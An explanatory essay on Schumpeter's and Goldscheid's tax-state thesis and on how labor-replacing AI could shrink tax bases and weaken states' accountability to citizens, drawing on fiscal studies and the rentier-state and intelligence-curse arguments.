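# Schumpeter's Tax State Thesis and AI's Threat to the Tax Base

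## What is the tax state, and why did Goldscheid and Schumpeter think it could fail?

A tax state is a state that gets most of its revenue by taking part of what private households and firms earn. Most rich countries are tax states, and they rely heavily on taxes on work. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do much of that work, governments might collect less, and a government that no longer needed taxes from its people might also give them less attention. Two Viennese writers, Rudolf Goldscheid and Joseph Schumpeter, gave classic form to an older question, whether a state can keep funding itself through taxes, in the last years of the First World War.

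Austria-Hungary had paid for the war largely on credit. *Eccentric Circles* (Wasserman 2023) recounts how the government suspended the currency's convertibility into gold in 1914, loosened its backing requirements, raised taxes and sold war bonds. There were eight Austrian and seventeen Hungarian bond issues, and although ordinary citizens subscribed, most of the money came from banks and industrial firms. Inflation rose, and the state could neither repay its debts nor stabilize the economy. Some circles in Vienna had come to take it as given that the prewar economic order could not bear such a burden.

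### Goldscheid's state with capital of its own

Goldscheid was an outsider with no university degree. He had written novels and plays, campaigned as a feminist and pacifist, and helped found the first sociological societies in Austria and Germany. His 1917 book, *Staatssozialismus oder Staatskapitalismus* (State Socialism or State Capitalism), sold out at once.

Its argument starts with the war, which had concentrated wealth in a few private hands and left the debts with the state and its poorer taxpayers. A state in that position owns little and owes a great deal, so it depends on the rich for taxes and on financial houses for loans, and cannot easily act against either. In *Krise des Steuerstaats*, the German economist Rudolf Hickel quotes Goldscheid's description of private capital becoming a sweatshop master standing between the state and the people.

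Goldscheid therefore wanted the state to own property again. A capital levy, meaning a one-time tax on wealth, would give it part ownership of the country's largest firms. He called this "repropriation" or "recapitalization", and thought only the percentage was left to discuss. As Wasserman explains, Goldscheid distinguished this "state capitalism" from a state socialism that takes over industries but leaves public finance as it was. Markets would continue, and the state would be the biggest capitalist in them, funded partly by the returns on its holdings. The socialist reviewer Julius Deutsch liked the emphasis on public finance but doubted that the government could take a share of every producer, when it might take over whole sectors instead.

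The plan served a larger idea that Goldscheid had worked on for a decade, *Menschenökonomie*, or human economy. In a 1926 lecture, printed in *Finanzwissenschaftliche Untersuchungen* (1928), he observed that everybody agrees human beings are a state's most precious good, but nobody draws the economic consequences. He proposed to treat the population as "organic capital", which wears out and needs renewal as machinery does. Spending on health or poverty relief then counts as upkeep rather than charity, and belongs in the operating budget. On this view, a state that says it cannot afford such spending has failed to put its finances in order.

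In the same lecture, Goldscheid complained that students of public finance had neglected how much the source of revenue determines what governments spend it on. This point matters for the later discussion of oil states and AI. Goldscheid was hopeful that a state with property of its own could afford to look after its people. But he assumed that people are economically worth the expense of supporting them, and AI that replaces labor would put that assumption in doubt.

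### From the prince's domain to the tax state

Schumpeter, then an economist in his mid-thirties, replied with a lecture to Vienna's sociological society, as the public finance scholar Richard Musgrave notes in *Schumpetrova kriza davčne države*. Goldscheid had founded the society. The lecture was published in 1918 as *Die Krise des Steuerstaats* (The Crisis of the Tax State). Its fourth chapter recently appeared in Russian as Schumpeter (2024), *Кризис налогового государства*, and the whole essay as Schumpeter (2025), *Кризис налогового государства. Социология империализмов*.

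Schumpeter gave Goldscheid full credit for fiscal sociology, the study of how public revenue and spending shape society and are shaped by it. He liked Goldscheid's line that the budget is the skeleton of the state, stripped of misleading ideology. But he doubted Goldscheid's diagnosis that the tax state was failing. He thought that judging this required knowing what the failure of a fiscal system looks like, so he examined the system that the tax state had replaced.

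Scholars now call this earlier kind of state the domain state. According to Mises Wire's *Schumpeter Explains the Origins of the Modern Tax State*, Schumpeter does not seem to have used that phrase, but wrote of a domain economy. A German or Austrian prince of the fourteenth century lived on dues from the peasants on his own land and income from mints, markets, tolls, mines and courts. He had no general right to tax, and his wars were a private affair that he paid for himself.

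During the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries this arrangement stopped working. Bad management of the estates played a part, but Schumpeter treated that as an accident because a better steward could have fixed it. Two other causes were more fundamental. Princes had to keep expensive courts, because paid posts there turned defiant country noblemen into loyal ones. They also had to hire soldiers, because their vassals no longer turned out reliably to fight. Fiefs had long been hereditary in practice, and the vassals saw themselves as independent owners. Around 1500 the Elector of Cologne had an ordinary income of 110,000 Rhenish guilders and the Elector of Brandenburg 40,000. The Habsburgs drew 300,000 from their hereditary lands, enough to keep 6,000 foot soldiers in the field for a year, while the Ottoman sultan could send 250,000 men.

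So the prince borrowed, and when he could borrow no more, he turned to the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. He admitted that he had no right to their money and promised never to ask again, but argued that a war against the Turks was a "common exigency" rather than his private quarrel. The estates agreed. Schumpeter considered this concession decisive because accepting that some needs were common created a public sphere separate from private households. After that, written guarantees could not keep taxes out for long.

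The change was slow. At first only those who had voted for a tax owed it, so a nobleman who left before the vote paid nothing. The estates distrusted the prince, so they collected the money through their own officials, who became the first tax bureaucracy. In Styria and Carinthia the estates spent some of the money on schools, while continuing to oppress the peasants. Across most of the continent the princes later seized this bureaucracy, and modern democracies then took it from the princes.

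Schumpeter argued that a country's social structure determines what kind of taxes it has and how high they are, but that once a tax exists, social forces can use it as a lever to change that structure. Later writers on taxation and democracy have found this his most useful claim. The lever works for whoever controls it, and in his historical account princes controlled it for centuries. He did not say that taxation makes a government answer to the people who pay. In a footnote he warned against saying that "the state" does this or that, because what matters is always whose interest is behind the action.

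### How much a tax can take

Schumpeter argued that the limits of taxation depend on people's motives for producing. In a bourgeois society, people work and save for themselves and their families, and the state lives as a parasite on what they produce. It must therefore leave them enough that they remain willing to produce with full energy. The limit varies with circumstances, and in a burst of patriotism people will bear taxes that would normally halt production. But there is always a limit, and Schumpeter worked out where it lies for each source of revenue.

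Each indirect tax, such as a duty on a particular good, has a rate that yields the most revenue. Above that rate, revenue falls, however urgently the government needs money. This rate is hard to find because a heavy duty changes how firms make and sell the product, and because other conditions, such as foreign competition or population, change in the meantime. Schumpeter thought nearly every government had set rates too high on some goods, which is why the British statesmen Pitt the Younger and Gladstone could raise revenue by cutting them.

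Schumpeter defined entrepreneurial profit narrowly, excluding interest, the premium for risk and the entrepreneur's own wage. It is the temporary gain that someone makes by successfully introducing a new method of production or a new form of business, before competitors catch up, and it is the reward for innovation under capitalism. Taxing away all of it would remove the main personal motive for industrial progress, and taxing away a large part would slow that progress, as he believed had already happened in Austria. An ideal tax office that judged every case individually could collect far more than real ones did, but it too would soon reach the limit.

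Schumpeter judged monopoly profit differently. If a cartel earns more than it needs to pay for all its means of production, including interest on its capital, the government can tax away almost the whole excess, because the cartel would still cover its costs and have reason to produce. The same is true of pure land rent. Suppose a field brings in 100 a year after running costs, and the owner has put 1,000 into drains and barns at an interest rate of 5 percent. Fifty of the 100 is a return on that investment, and taxing it would discourage further improvements. The other 50 is payment for what nature supplied, and the land will still be there if the owner receives none of it. He added that one must not deduct interest on the land's purchase price when calculating rent. A buyer pays for the expected rent in advance, so the deduction would make the rent appear to be zero.

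Some windfall gains also belong in this group. All of these are ideal to tax if officials can distinguish them from incomes that merely look similar. He wrote that nobody had yet managed this, and he compared most attempts to loading a sack of flour onto a donkey's shadow. A great deal of money therefore depends on whether AI firms' profits are a reward for innovation or the yield of a monopoly. His scheme explains why the distinction matters, but it doesn't determine which kind of profit these firms earn.

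Taxes on interest and wages can also weaken motive. Such a tax can raise what employers have to pay for capital and labor, and so hold back expansion. If it falls on the recipients instead, it may occasionally make them save or work more, but Schumpeter considered this rare for capital, and important for labor only where the working day had been short. Otherwise saving dries up, owners stop repairing equipment, and skilled people see no point in doing better than average. He left out the flight of capital and workers to countries with lower taxes, though he thought it important for Austria. The only large income that could bear a tax of any size was that of a childless millionaire living on inherited wealth, and there were few of those.

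That left state ownership of businesses, which was Goldscheid's solution. Schumpeter expected little from it. He argued that as long as most of the economy is private, a public enterprise must follow market rules. It has to borrow its capital and pay interest on it, and its managers are rarely gifted entrepreneurs. Even a state monopoly's profit would probably not be much more than the government could collect by taxing the same industry in private hands. The argument would no longer apply if the state took over most of the economy, but then it would no longer be a tax state. This reasoning is strong if the state buys firms with borrowed money, but weaker against Goldscheid's actual plan, under which the state would acquire its shares through a levy and owe no interest on them.

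Hickel objects more broadly that Schumpeter considered how taxes affect private effort but left out how public spending supports it. Roads and schools increase the income that a government can tax, and so might the upkeep of "organic capital" that Goldscheid insisted on. The tax state's limits are therefore less fixed than Schumpeter's essay suggests.

### What Schumpeter meant by a crisis

Schumpeter used the word "crisis" only for a fiscal breakdown that follows from deep and irreversible social change, as when the feudal levy dissolved and left princes with armies they could not pay. A budget deficit or a bankruptcy was not enough, because any fiscal system can break down through bad luck or bad management, and people can then restart it on the same principle. The war debt did not qualify either. In his view, a single disturbance, however large, could not by chance cause the tax state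 to fail permanently, and the war could at most have exposed an existing weakness.

Schumpeter then described the crisis that the tax state would not survive. The people demand more and more public spending, and governments use growing sums for purposes for which private earners never created them. Ever greater power stands behind these demands, and finally all classes adopt new ideas about private property and how to live. Taxes can then no longer rest on individual self-interest, and society has to find some other motive for economic effort. "No doubt," he concluded, "the tax state can collapse." Wasserman says that Schumpeter saw no structural weakness in the modern state, which is hard to reconcile with that sentence. Schumpeter did deny that the moment had arrived. According to Mises Wire's *The Crisis of the American Tax State*, he judged that Europe's states would survive their war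 debts, but still wrote that "the hour will come".

In this account the pressure comes from spending. The tax base, meaning the income, spending or property that governments tax, still exists, and it fails only because voters demand more from it than people's self-interest will tolerate. Schumpeter did not describe an economy in which the base shrinks because employers no longer need to pay people for work, so applying his thesis to AI extends it. Hickel, writing in the 1980s about slow growth and unemployment, came close to this case. He asked what happens when a state's revenue weakens and its obligations rise but the public never comes to want a different economic order, and he observed that Schumpeter gave no answer.

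### The levy and the later verdicts

Like Goldscheid, Schumpeter recommended a capital levy to deal with the debt. He acknowledged this agreement in a footnote but added that they understood the levy quite differently. Goldscheid wanted the state to keep what it took and fund itself from it, while Schumpeter wanted the proceeds to reduce the debt, after which the state would go back to relying on taxes and owning little.

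Schumpeter had the chance to try the levy he had recommended when he became finance minister of the new Austrian republic in March 1919. Newspapers discussed his plan and Goldscheid's that spring. A writer in *Der Morgen* preferred Goldscheid's, and by June the press was mentioning Goldscheid as a possible successor. Schumpeter left office in October without getting a levy passed. Parliament enacted one in 1920, but inflation destroyed much of its value over the next two years. Inflation also wiped out most of the war debt, which in effect imposed a levy on bondholders that nobody had voted for. Austria remained a tax state, as Schumpeter had predicted, though not by the route he had recommended, and Goldscheid's alternative was never tried.

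Later economists have disagreed over whether Goldscheid or Schumpeter understood the tax state better. Musgrave, in *Schumpeter's Crisis of the Tax State* (1992), found that both men had underestimated the tax state's resilience and its capacity to sustain growing budgets. Richard Wagner, in *The Tax State as Source of Perpetual Crisis* (2015), sides with Goldscheid, arguing that a society that mixes private and collective property continually produces fiscal crises. This argument supports Goldscheid's diagnosis more than his cure, because a state that held shares in every large firm would mix the two kinds of property further.

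The historical record supports Musgrave on the size of budgets. In 1929 Schumpeter argued that the income tax suited the liberal nineteenth century and was reaching its historical limits. Hickel considers that judgment premature because the income tax burden kept rising for decades afterward. He adds that the increase fell disproportionately on wages and salaries. The tax state outlasted the forecasts of its end partly by taxing wages and salaries more heavily, and these are the part of the tax base that labor-replacing AI would hit first.

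## Would AI that replaces workers reduce what governments collect?

The effect depends first on how much of a government's revenue comes from work, and estimates for the United States differ widely. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, attributes 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 to labor by adding all individual income tax to all payroll taxes. But Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of many businesses, none of which is pay for work. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* gives a figure of about three quarters, and a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), gives two thirds. Since individual income tax supplies about 49 percent of federal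 revenue, the three-quarters figure implies that nearly a fifth of that tax falls on capital, and the two-thirds figure implies about a third. The lower figures are a better guide to what AI puts at risk, because shareholders can still receive dividends when workers lose their jobs.

These are federal figures, and American states and cities rely more on sales and property taxes. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue on average, and consumption taxes close to a third. For the European Union, data in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) imply that labor taxes bring in about 19 percent of value added (output minus the inputs that firms buy from one another), consumption taxes about 16 percent and capital taxes about 9 percent. The average tax rate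 is 37 percent on labor income and just under 20 percent on capital income. Most OECD countries also tax labor income more heavily than capital income (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*). This gap is why a shift from wages to profits reduces government revenue.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose a country taxes labor income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 of every 100 units of income. The government collects 21 from labor and 8 from capital, or 29 in total. If AI moves 10 units from wages to profits, the government collects 17.5 from labor and 10 from capital, or 27.5, a loss of 1.5 percent of national income. But AI would presumably also raise output, and an economy about 5.5 percent larger (29 divided by 27.5) would bring in the original amount. Growing at 2 percent a year, the economy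 would reach that size in less than three years.

If the labor share falls to zero, the government collects only 20, and output has to rise by 45 percent to restore the old amount. That is a lot of growth, but not for an economy in which machines do all the work, so even this extreme case need not leave the government with less money in real terms.

Whether the old amount is enough depends on what the government has to pay for. Growth helps with a debt or a pension that rises only with prices. It helps much less with schools and hospitals if teachers' and nurses' pay keeps up with a richer economy, or if voters want better services as they get richer. In those cases, the drop from 29 to 27.5 percent leaves a shortfall.

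*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models a much faster change. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is about a third higher than it would be without AI, so total labor income hardly changes. Tabarrok (2026) stresses this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* because people often assume that a falling labor share means falling labor income. At the invented tax rates above, revenue would fall from 29 to about 26.8 percent of income but rise by more than a fifth in real terms. But the same scenario leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, so the government would also have many more people to support.

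The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, used similar arithmetic in May 2026 to argue that the tax base is safe. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* starts from a US labor share of 57 percent and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. A year of ordinary growth raises revenue to $4.9 trillion. To cancel that gain, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in one year, but it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. For revenue to stay below its starting level for a decade, the share would have to keep falling, to about 21 percent.

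ITIF assumes that lost wages yield no tax revenue, though some would return as taxable profits. That assumption works against its own case, but its other choices make the tax base look safer than it is. It assumes growth from $4.7 to $4.9 trillion, which is more than 4 percent and matches US growth only before adjusting for inflation. Real growth has averaged about 2 percent, and at that rate the ten-year threshold rises from 21 percent to about 39 percent. ITIF also assumes a 17 percent tax rate on labor, which implies that labor supplies only 57 percent of revenue, well below even RAND's lower figure.

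The larger problem is that ITIF tests only whether revenue would fall below its starting dollar amount. If revenue in year ten only matched that amount, it would have dropped from about 17 percent of GDP to 11 percent, and the government might be unable to pay for anything like its present services. The calculation is good evidence that revenue will not shrink outright, but it doesn't show that revenue will grow as fast as the economy. ITIF bases its forecast of a steady labor share on history, in which displaced workers moved into new occupations. AI that could also do the new jobs would break that pattern.

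### Who earns the income that workers lose

All these calculations assume that money no longer paid in wages becomes profit that the government can tax. Price and Suresh examined what happens if it does not. They considered four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or sell it at roughly the cost of running it. They worked through each scenario for a complete replacement of human labor and for a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

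Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay. If AI firms charge monopoly prices, they would at least earn large taxable profits while workers look for jobs, but if they sell AI at cost, the government would lose corporate tax revenue too. If workers find no new jobs and AI firms charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages would become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labor. Revenue would fall most if job losses were permanent and AI were cheap, because both wages and profits would shrink. Households would also have less to spend, which would hurt other firms and reduce the taxes they pay.

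Cheap AI leaves governments little to tax. Suppose households pay accountants 100 for some work, and the government takes 35 of it in labor taxes. AI then becomes able to do the work for 10. A monopolist who charges 90 makes a profit of 80 and pays 16 in tax at a rate of 20 percent. If many firms offer the same service, competition pushes the price down to 10, and there is no profit to tax. Households then save 90, but that saving isn't taxed as income. The government recovers some revenue only if they spend the money on things it taxes.

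Lower prices let the government buy more with each dollar, so its real loss of revenue is smaller than its loss in dollars. But its debt stays the same in dollars, and Price and Suresh warn that widespread price cuts could reduce GDP and tax receipts in dollar terms even if real output doesn't fall. A competitive AI market would produce little of the monopoly profit that Schumpeter considered ideal to tax.

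The loss of revenue also depends on which workers AI replaces. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals to be affected most. Under a progressive income tax, each of those jobs brings in far more revenue than an average one. A modest fall in the labor share could therefore reduce revenue by more than one would estimate using a single labor tax rate.

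### When public services grow with the economy

In Europe, Bastani and colleagues asked whether growth from AI would make existing public services easier to afford. They measured the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest on debt, as a share of value added:

*deficit = public services − labor taxes − capital taxes − consumption taxes − everything else*

"Everything else" covers other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending, and is held constant as a share of the economy. Tax rates are also held constant, so only two things can change the deficit. Each percentage point of value added that moves from labor to capital raises the deficit by 0.174 points, the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital. Each point by which public services grow as a share of the economy raises the deficit by about 1.2 points, which is the cost of the services plus the consumption tax lost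 when private spending takes a smaller share.

In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, initially saving 20 percent on each task. Public services grow with people's demand for them in one run of the model and stay frozen at their present real level in the other.

| Share of tasks newly automated (private / public) | Output growth if services follow demand | Change in deficit, points of value added | Output growth if services stay fixed | Change in deficit, points of value added |
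|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 2.2% | +0.17 | 2.5% | −0.31 |
| 5% / 2.5% | 12.3% | +0.87 | 14.0% | −1.54 |
| 10% / 5% | 28.0% | +1.77 | 33.0% | −3.11 |

In the benchmark case with services following demand, wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. Tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy because most of the new income comes from capital, which is taxed at a lower rate. Services grow by about 11 percent. Nearly all of the 0.87-point increase in the deficit comes from the shift toward capital, and roughly a tenth of a point or less comes from services becoming relatively more expensive. The total increase is about two thirds as large as the rise in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

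If governments freeze services, the deficit shrinks instead, but private consumption then grows by 17 percent while people get no additional health care or schooling. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit. So in this model AI leaves European governments with more money, and the deficit worsens only if they expand services as much as their citizens want.

The size of the effect depends mainly on how unequally a country taxes labor and capital. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia. If cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, the savings more than cover the benchmark increase in the deficit. Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so their model leaves out lost wages and new claims for unemployment benefits, which are central to RAND's scenarios.

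### What growth would do to the debt

American projections depend on public spending in much the same way. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from a Congressional Budget Office forecast that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. In the paper's first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is then 16 percent higher than in the forecast, and the debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower.

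Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. The remaining 7 come from the effects of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall behind. Federal spending outside the big pension and health programs has shown no downward trend relative to GDP for decades. That record also makes Bastani's frozen services seem less realistic than the other European case.

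The other three scenarios are worse for workers. In the second, all the additional income goes to the richest fifth of people. The third adds job losses that cut the number of workers by 2 percent. In the fourth, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and the owners of capital receive all the gains. Debt reaches about 125 percent of GDP in each of these scenarios, according to an interview published by Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* explains that job losses alone do not change the debt path because output stays the same by assumption.

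The fourth scenario has twice the productivity gain of the second but leaves the debt about as high. Light taxes on capital and higher interest rates would both help explain this. Still, all four scenarios leave the debt well below the official forecast. Each assumes growth, and all are much milder than RAND's case of complete displacement. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that an exceptional productivity boom could cut annual deficits by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that side effects such as longer lives could undo more than half of that improvement.

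### What had happened by late 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market and small effects on productivity, using data mostly up to June. AI is therefore unlikely to have cut tax receipts from wages much so far. The US labor share was already at the bottom of its postwar range of 57 to 64 percent in 2023, too early for recent AI to be the main cause.

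Profits have changed much more. US pre-tax corporate earnings rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). That is far faster than the economy grew, but it does not show that AI shifted the money from workers to firms. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the additional earnings would bring in at most about $250 billion in tax. The actual amount depends on how much firms can deduct or report in other countries.

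### Taxes that could take over from labor taxes

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out the order in which governments might change their main tax. Governments now rely mainly on labor taxes, supported by taxes on consumption and capital. If AI displaces most human work, labor taxes stop being useful. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most these taxes can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 percent. Consumption taxes then become the main source of revenue. They apply to spending from both wages and profits, and at a constant rate they do not discourage saving, because spending is taxed the same now or later. A constant-rate consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, so part of it works like the capital levy that Goldscheid and Schumpeter wanted.

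By a rough estimate from the European data, if all labor income became capital income, governments would lose about 9 percent of value added at present tax rates. They could recover it by raising the average consumption tax from about 20 to about 31 percent, or the capital tax from about 20 to about 29 percent. These rates are high but not unheard of. The consumption tax figure holds only if people spend the same share of their income as before. Wealthy owners of capital save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, and governments collect no consumption tax on that money until they spend it.

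In Korinek and Lockwood's last stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing part of it themselves, for instance to build more computers. Since no person consumes that part, a consumption tax doesn't cover it, and governments have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to harvesting a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent.

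A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, works as a consumption tax if only final consumers pay it. Taxes on robots or computing power raise the cost of production, so by the same reasoning Korinek and Lockwood would keep them for the last stage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports that OpenAI has called for taxes on automated labor and AI-driven returns to capital. OpenAI proposed no rates, so nobody can estimate how much these taxes would raise.

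Like Schumpeter, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing rent heavily if officials can identify it. Rent here means profit above the normal return that investors need. It can be hard to identify because a very profitable AI firm may have a monopoly, or it may be the one success among many risky ventures that investors would not have funded without the prospect of high profits. The potential revenue is large. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP. Raising the public share of those profits from 15 to 33 percent would halve that requirement.

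John Iselin of the Yale Budget Lab, quoted in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), expects AI growth to raise US revenue but says the government will leave much of the potential revenue uncollected unless it changes how it taxes capital. Experts disagree about how far one country can make such changes alone. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Bastani argues that higher capital taxes need international coordination, because capital would otherwise leave, while the tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider favors simply raising corporate taxes. ITIF objects that raising them would reduce investment in AI and in research.

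Firms can also shift profits abroad on paper without moving the business, for example by assigning software patents to a foreign subsidiary. In the invented country with a 20 percent capital tax, suppose firms book half of the new profits abroad, which lowers the average tax on the new profits to 10 percent. When the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, revenue drops to 26.5 percent of income instead of 27.5 percent. At a labor share of zero, output would have to more than double to restore the original revenue, compared with a 45 percent increase without this shifting.

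Countries that import their AI stand to lose the most tax revenue. Bastani and colleagues found that if foreigners own the additional capital, deficits can rise even if public services are held constant, because those owners receive and spend their income abroad. A tax on digital services sold to a country's residents reaches foreign firms wherever they book their profits. But Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to sales to final consumers, because taxing the AI that businesses use would raise the cost of everything they make with it.

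## Why might a state that no longer taxes work stop answering to its citizens?

A government could collect more money than ever from an automated economy and still have less reason to look after its people. The argument for this depends on where the money comes from rather than how much there is:

1. States invest in their people partly because productive people pay more tax.
2. AI makes most income independent of people's work.
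3. The state can then live on taxes from a few AI firms, or on the earnings of AI that it owns.
4. The state therefore gains less by investing in its citizens, and citizens lose fiscal leverage, meaning the bargaining power they have because the state needs their taxes.

The conclusion combines two losses that can happen separately. The government loses a financial reason to invest in its citizens, and citizens lose fiscal leverage over the government. A government may cut school budgets because graduates no longer bring in revenue, even if nobody has threatened to withhold a tax. Citizens have fiscal leverage only if they can make taxes harder to collect. Few employees can refuse to pay, since employers deduct the tax from their wages. But people can hide income, work less or move abroad, so a government that depends on taxing their earnings has to keep them fairly willing to cooperate.

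### A theory about oil

The claim that a government becomes less accountable when it doesn't need its people's taxes comes from scholars of oil states, not from Schumpeter. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote about countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad, with Iran as his main case. Oil employed few Iranians but paid for a growing state. Mahdavy argued that a government that can expand its services without heavy taxation becomes unusually independent of its people.

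Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed this into a general theory in their 1987 book *The Rentier State*. In a rentier state, few people help produce the rent, and the government receives it first. The government then hands out jobs, subsidies and services while asking for little in return, so people have weaker grounds for demanding a say.

Mahdavy and Beblawi considered it essential that the rent came from abroad. Rent earned at home comes out of the income of other domestic producers, whom the government could also tax. American AI firms earn much of their income from American customers, so the comparison with oil works only if those customers don't depend on people's work either. If AI firms sell mainly to businesses that employ people, the government still has wages to tax.

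Writers on AI seem to have taken the argument from this literature rather than from Goldscheid or Schumpeter's essay, and very few, if any, mention either. The main versions cite Beblawi and Luciani, the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl on oil states, and the sociologist Charles Tilly on how war made rulers depend on their subjects.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) start from the view that "powerful actors", such as states and large companies, care about people for two reasons, neither of which is kindness. People offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect whether powerful actors keep their power, by voting or by credibly threatening a regime. The first reason leads states to build schools and roads, run reliable courts and even protect free speech, because these make people more productive.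 AI that does the work more cheaply would remove that reason. Drago and Laine named the result after the resource curse, the claim that wealth from natural resources tends to harm a country's growth or its politics.

A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human being, as most parents would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers may well survive, but the incentive to fund schools will not. Their conclusion holds only if the government's need for parents' votes also weakens, because a government that needs those votes has a reason to fund schools whether or not the pupils will ever pay tax.

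Drago and Laine believe such a state will stop answering to its citizens, and that AI will weaken accountability more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run its industry, army and ministries, while AI and robots could replace them in all three. Oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them, but AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. Fear of revolt has pushed some oil monarchs to build welfare states, but Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt a far weaker threat. They add that a government that taxed AI firms to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

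Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is a rich country coming to depend on corporate taxes as heavily as oil states depend on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The United States is nowhere near this. The Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The test also measures exposure more than harm, since Norway would show the warning sign and Drago and Laine consider Norway a success.

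Many countries may never be able to fund themselves by taxing AI firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain and finds that ordinary corporate tax would reach almost none of the profit from AI, because British companies would pay that profit to the AI's foreign owners as license fees and deduct the fees from their taxable income. Britain would have to tax AI revenue directly or tax the payments as they leave the country. A government that did neither would still need to tax its people, who would have little income left to tax. The premise that a state can fund itself from AI firms therefore fits the United States and China better than most other countries.

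### What else a state needs from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, for example through elections, and partly because governments cannot function without people. It treats taxes as one part of this dependence and lists three things that citizens now supply and AI might replace.

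The first argument concerns tax revenue and is close to Drago and Laine's. The second concerns the security forces. A government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it draws its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both risks. The third argument concerns the legal system, where people write, interpret and enforce the laws using their own judgment. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become too complex for people to use without AI's help.

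In this account, citizens can lose influence even if the government does not run short of money. In the milder of their two scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with higher tax revenue, less crime and better public services, whose citizens have less and less influence over it. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The government can roll back civil liberties more easily because it no longer needs much from the people who would object. The political worry therefore remains even if tax revenue rises as Bastani and colleagues projected. It would go away if ITIF is right that displaced workers will find other jobs, because the government would then still depend on their work.

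Citing several kinds of dependence makes the argument harder to dismiss, but less clear about how much taxes matter. A state might get all its revenue from AI firms and still rely on human soldiers, judges and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much influence citizens would keep in that case.

### Pensioners and the power to vote

The treatment of pensioners suggests that votes protect people separately from taxes. Rich democracies spend heavily on old people, and politicians are reluctant to cut pensions, even though pensioners pay little tax on work and a government cannot expect to recover the price of a hip replacement from their future earnings. If governments cared only about people whose work they could tax, pensioners would be the first to suffer.

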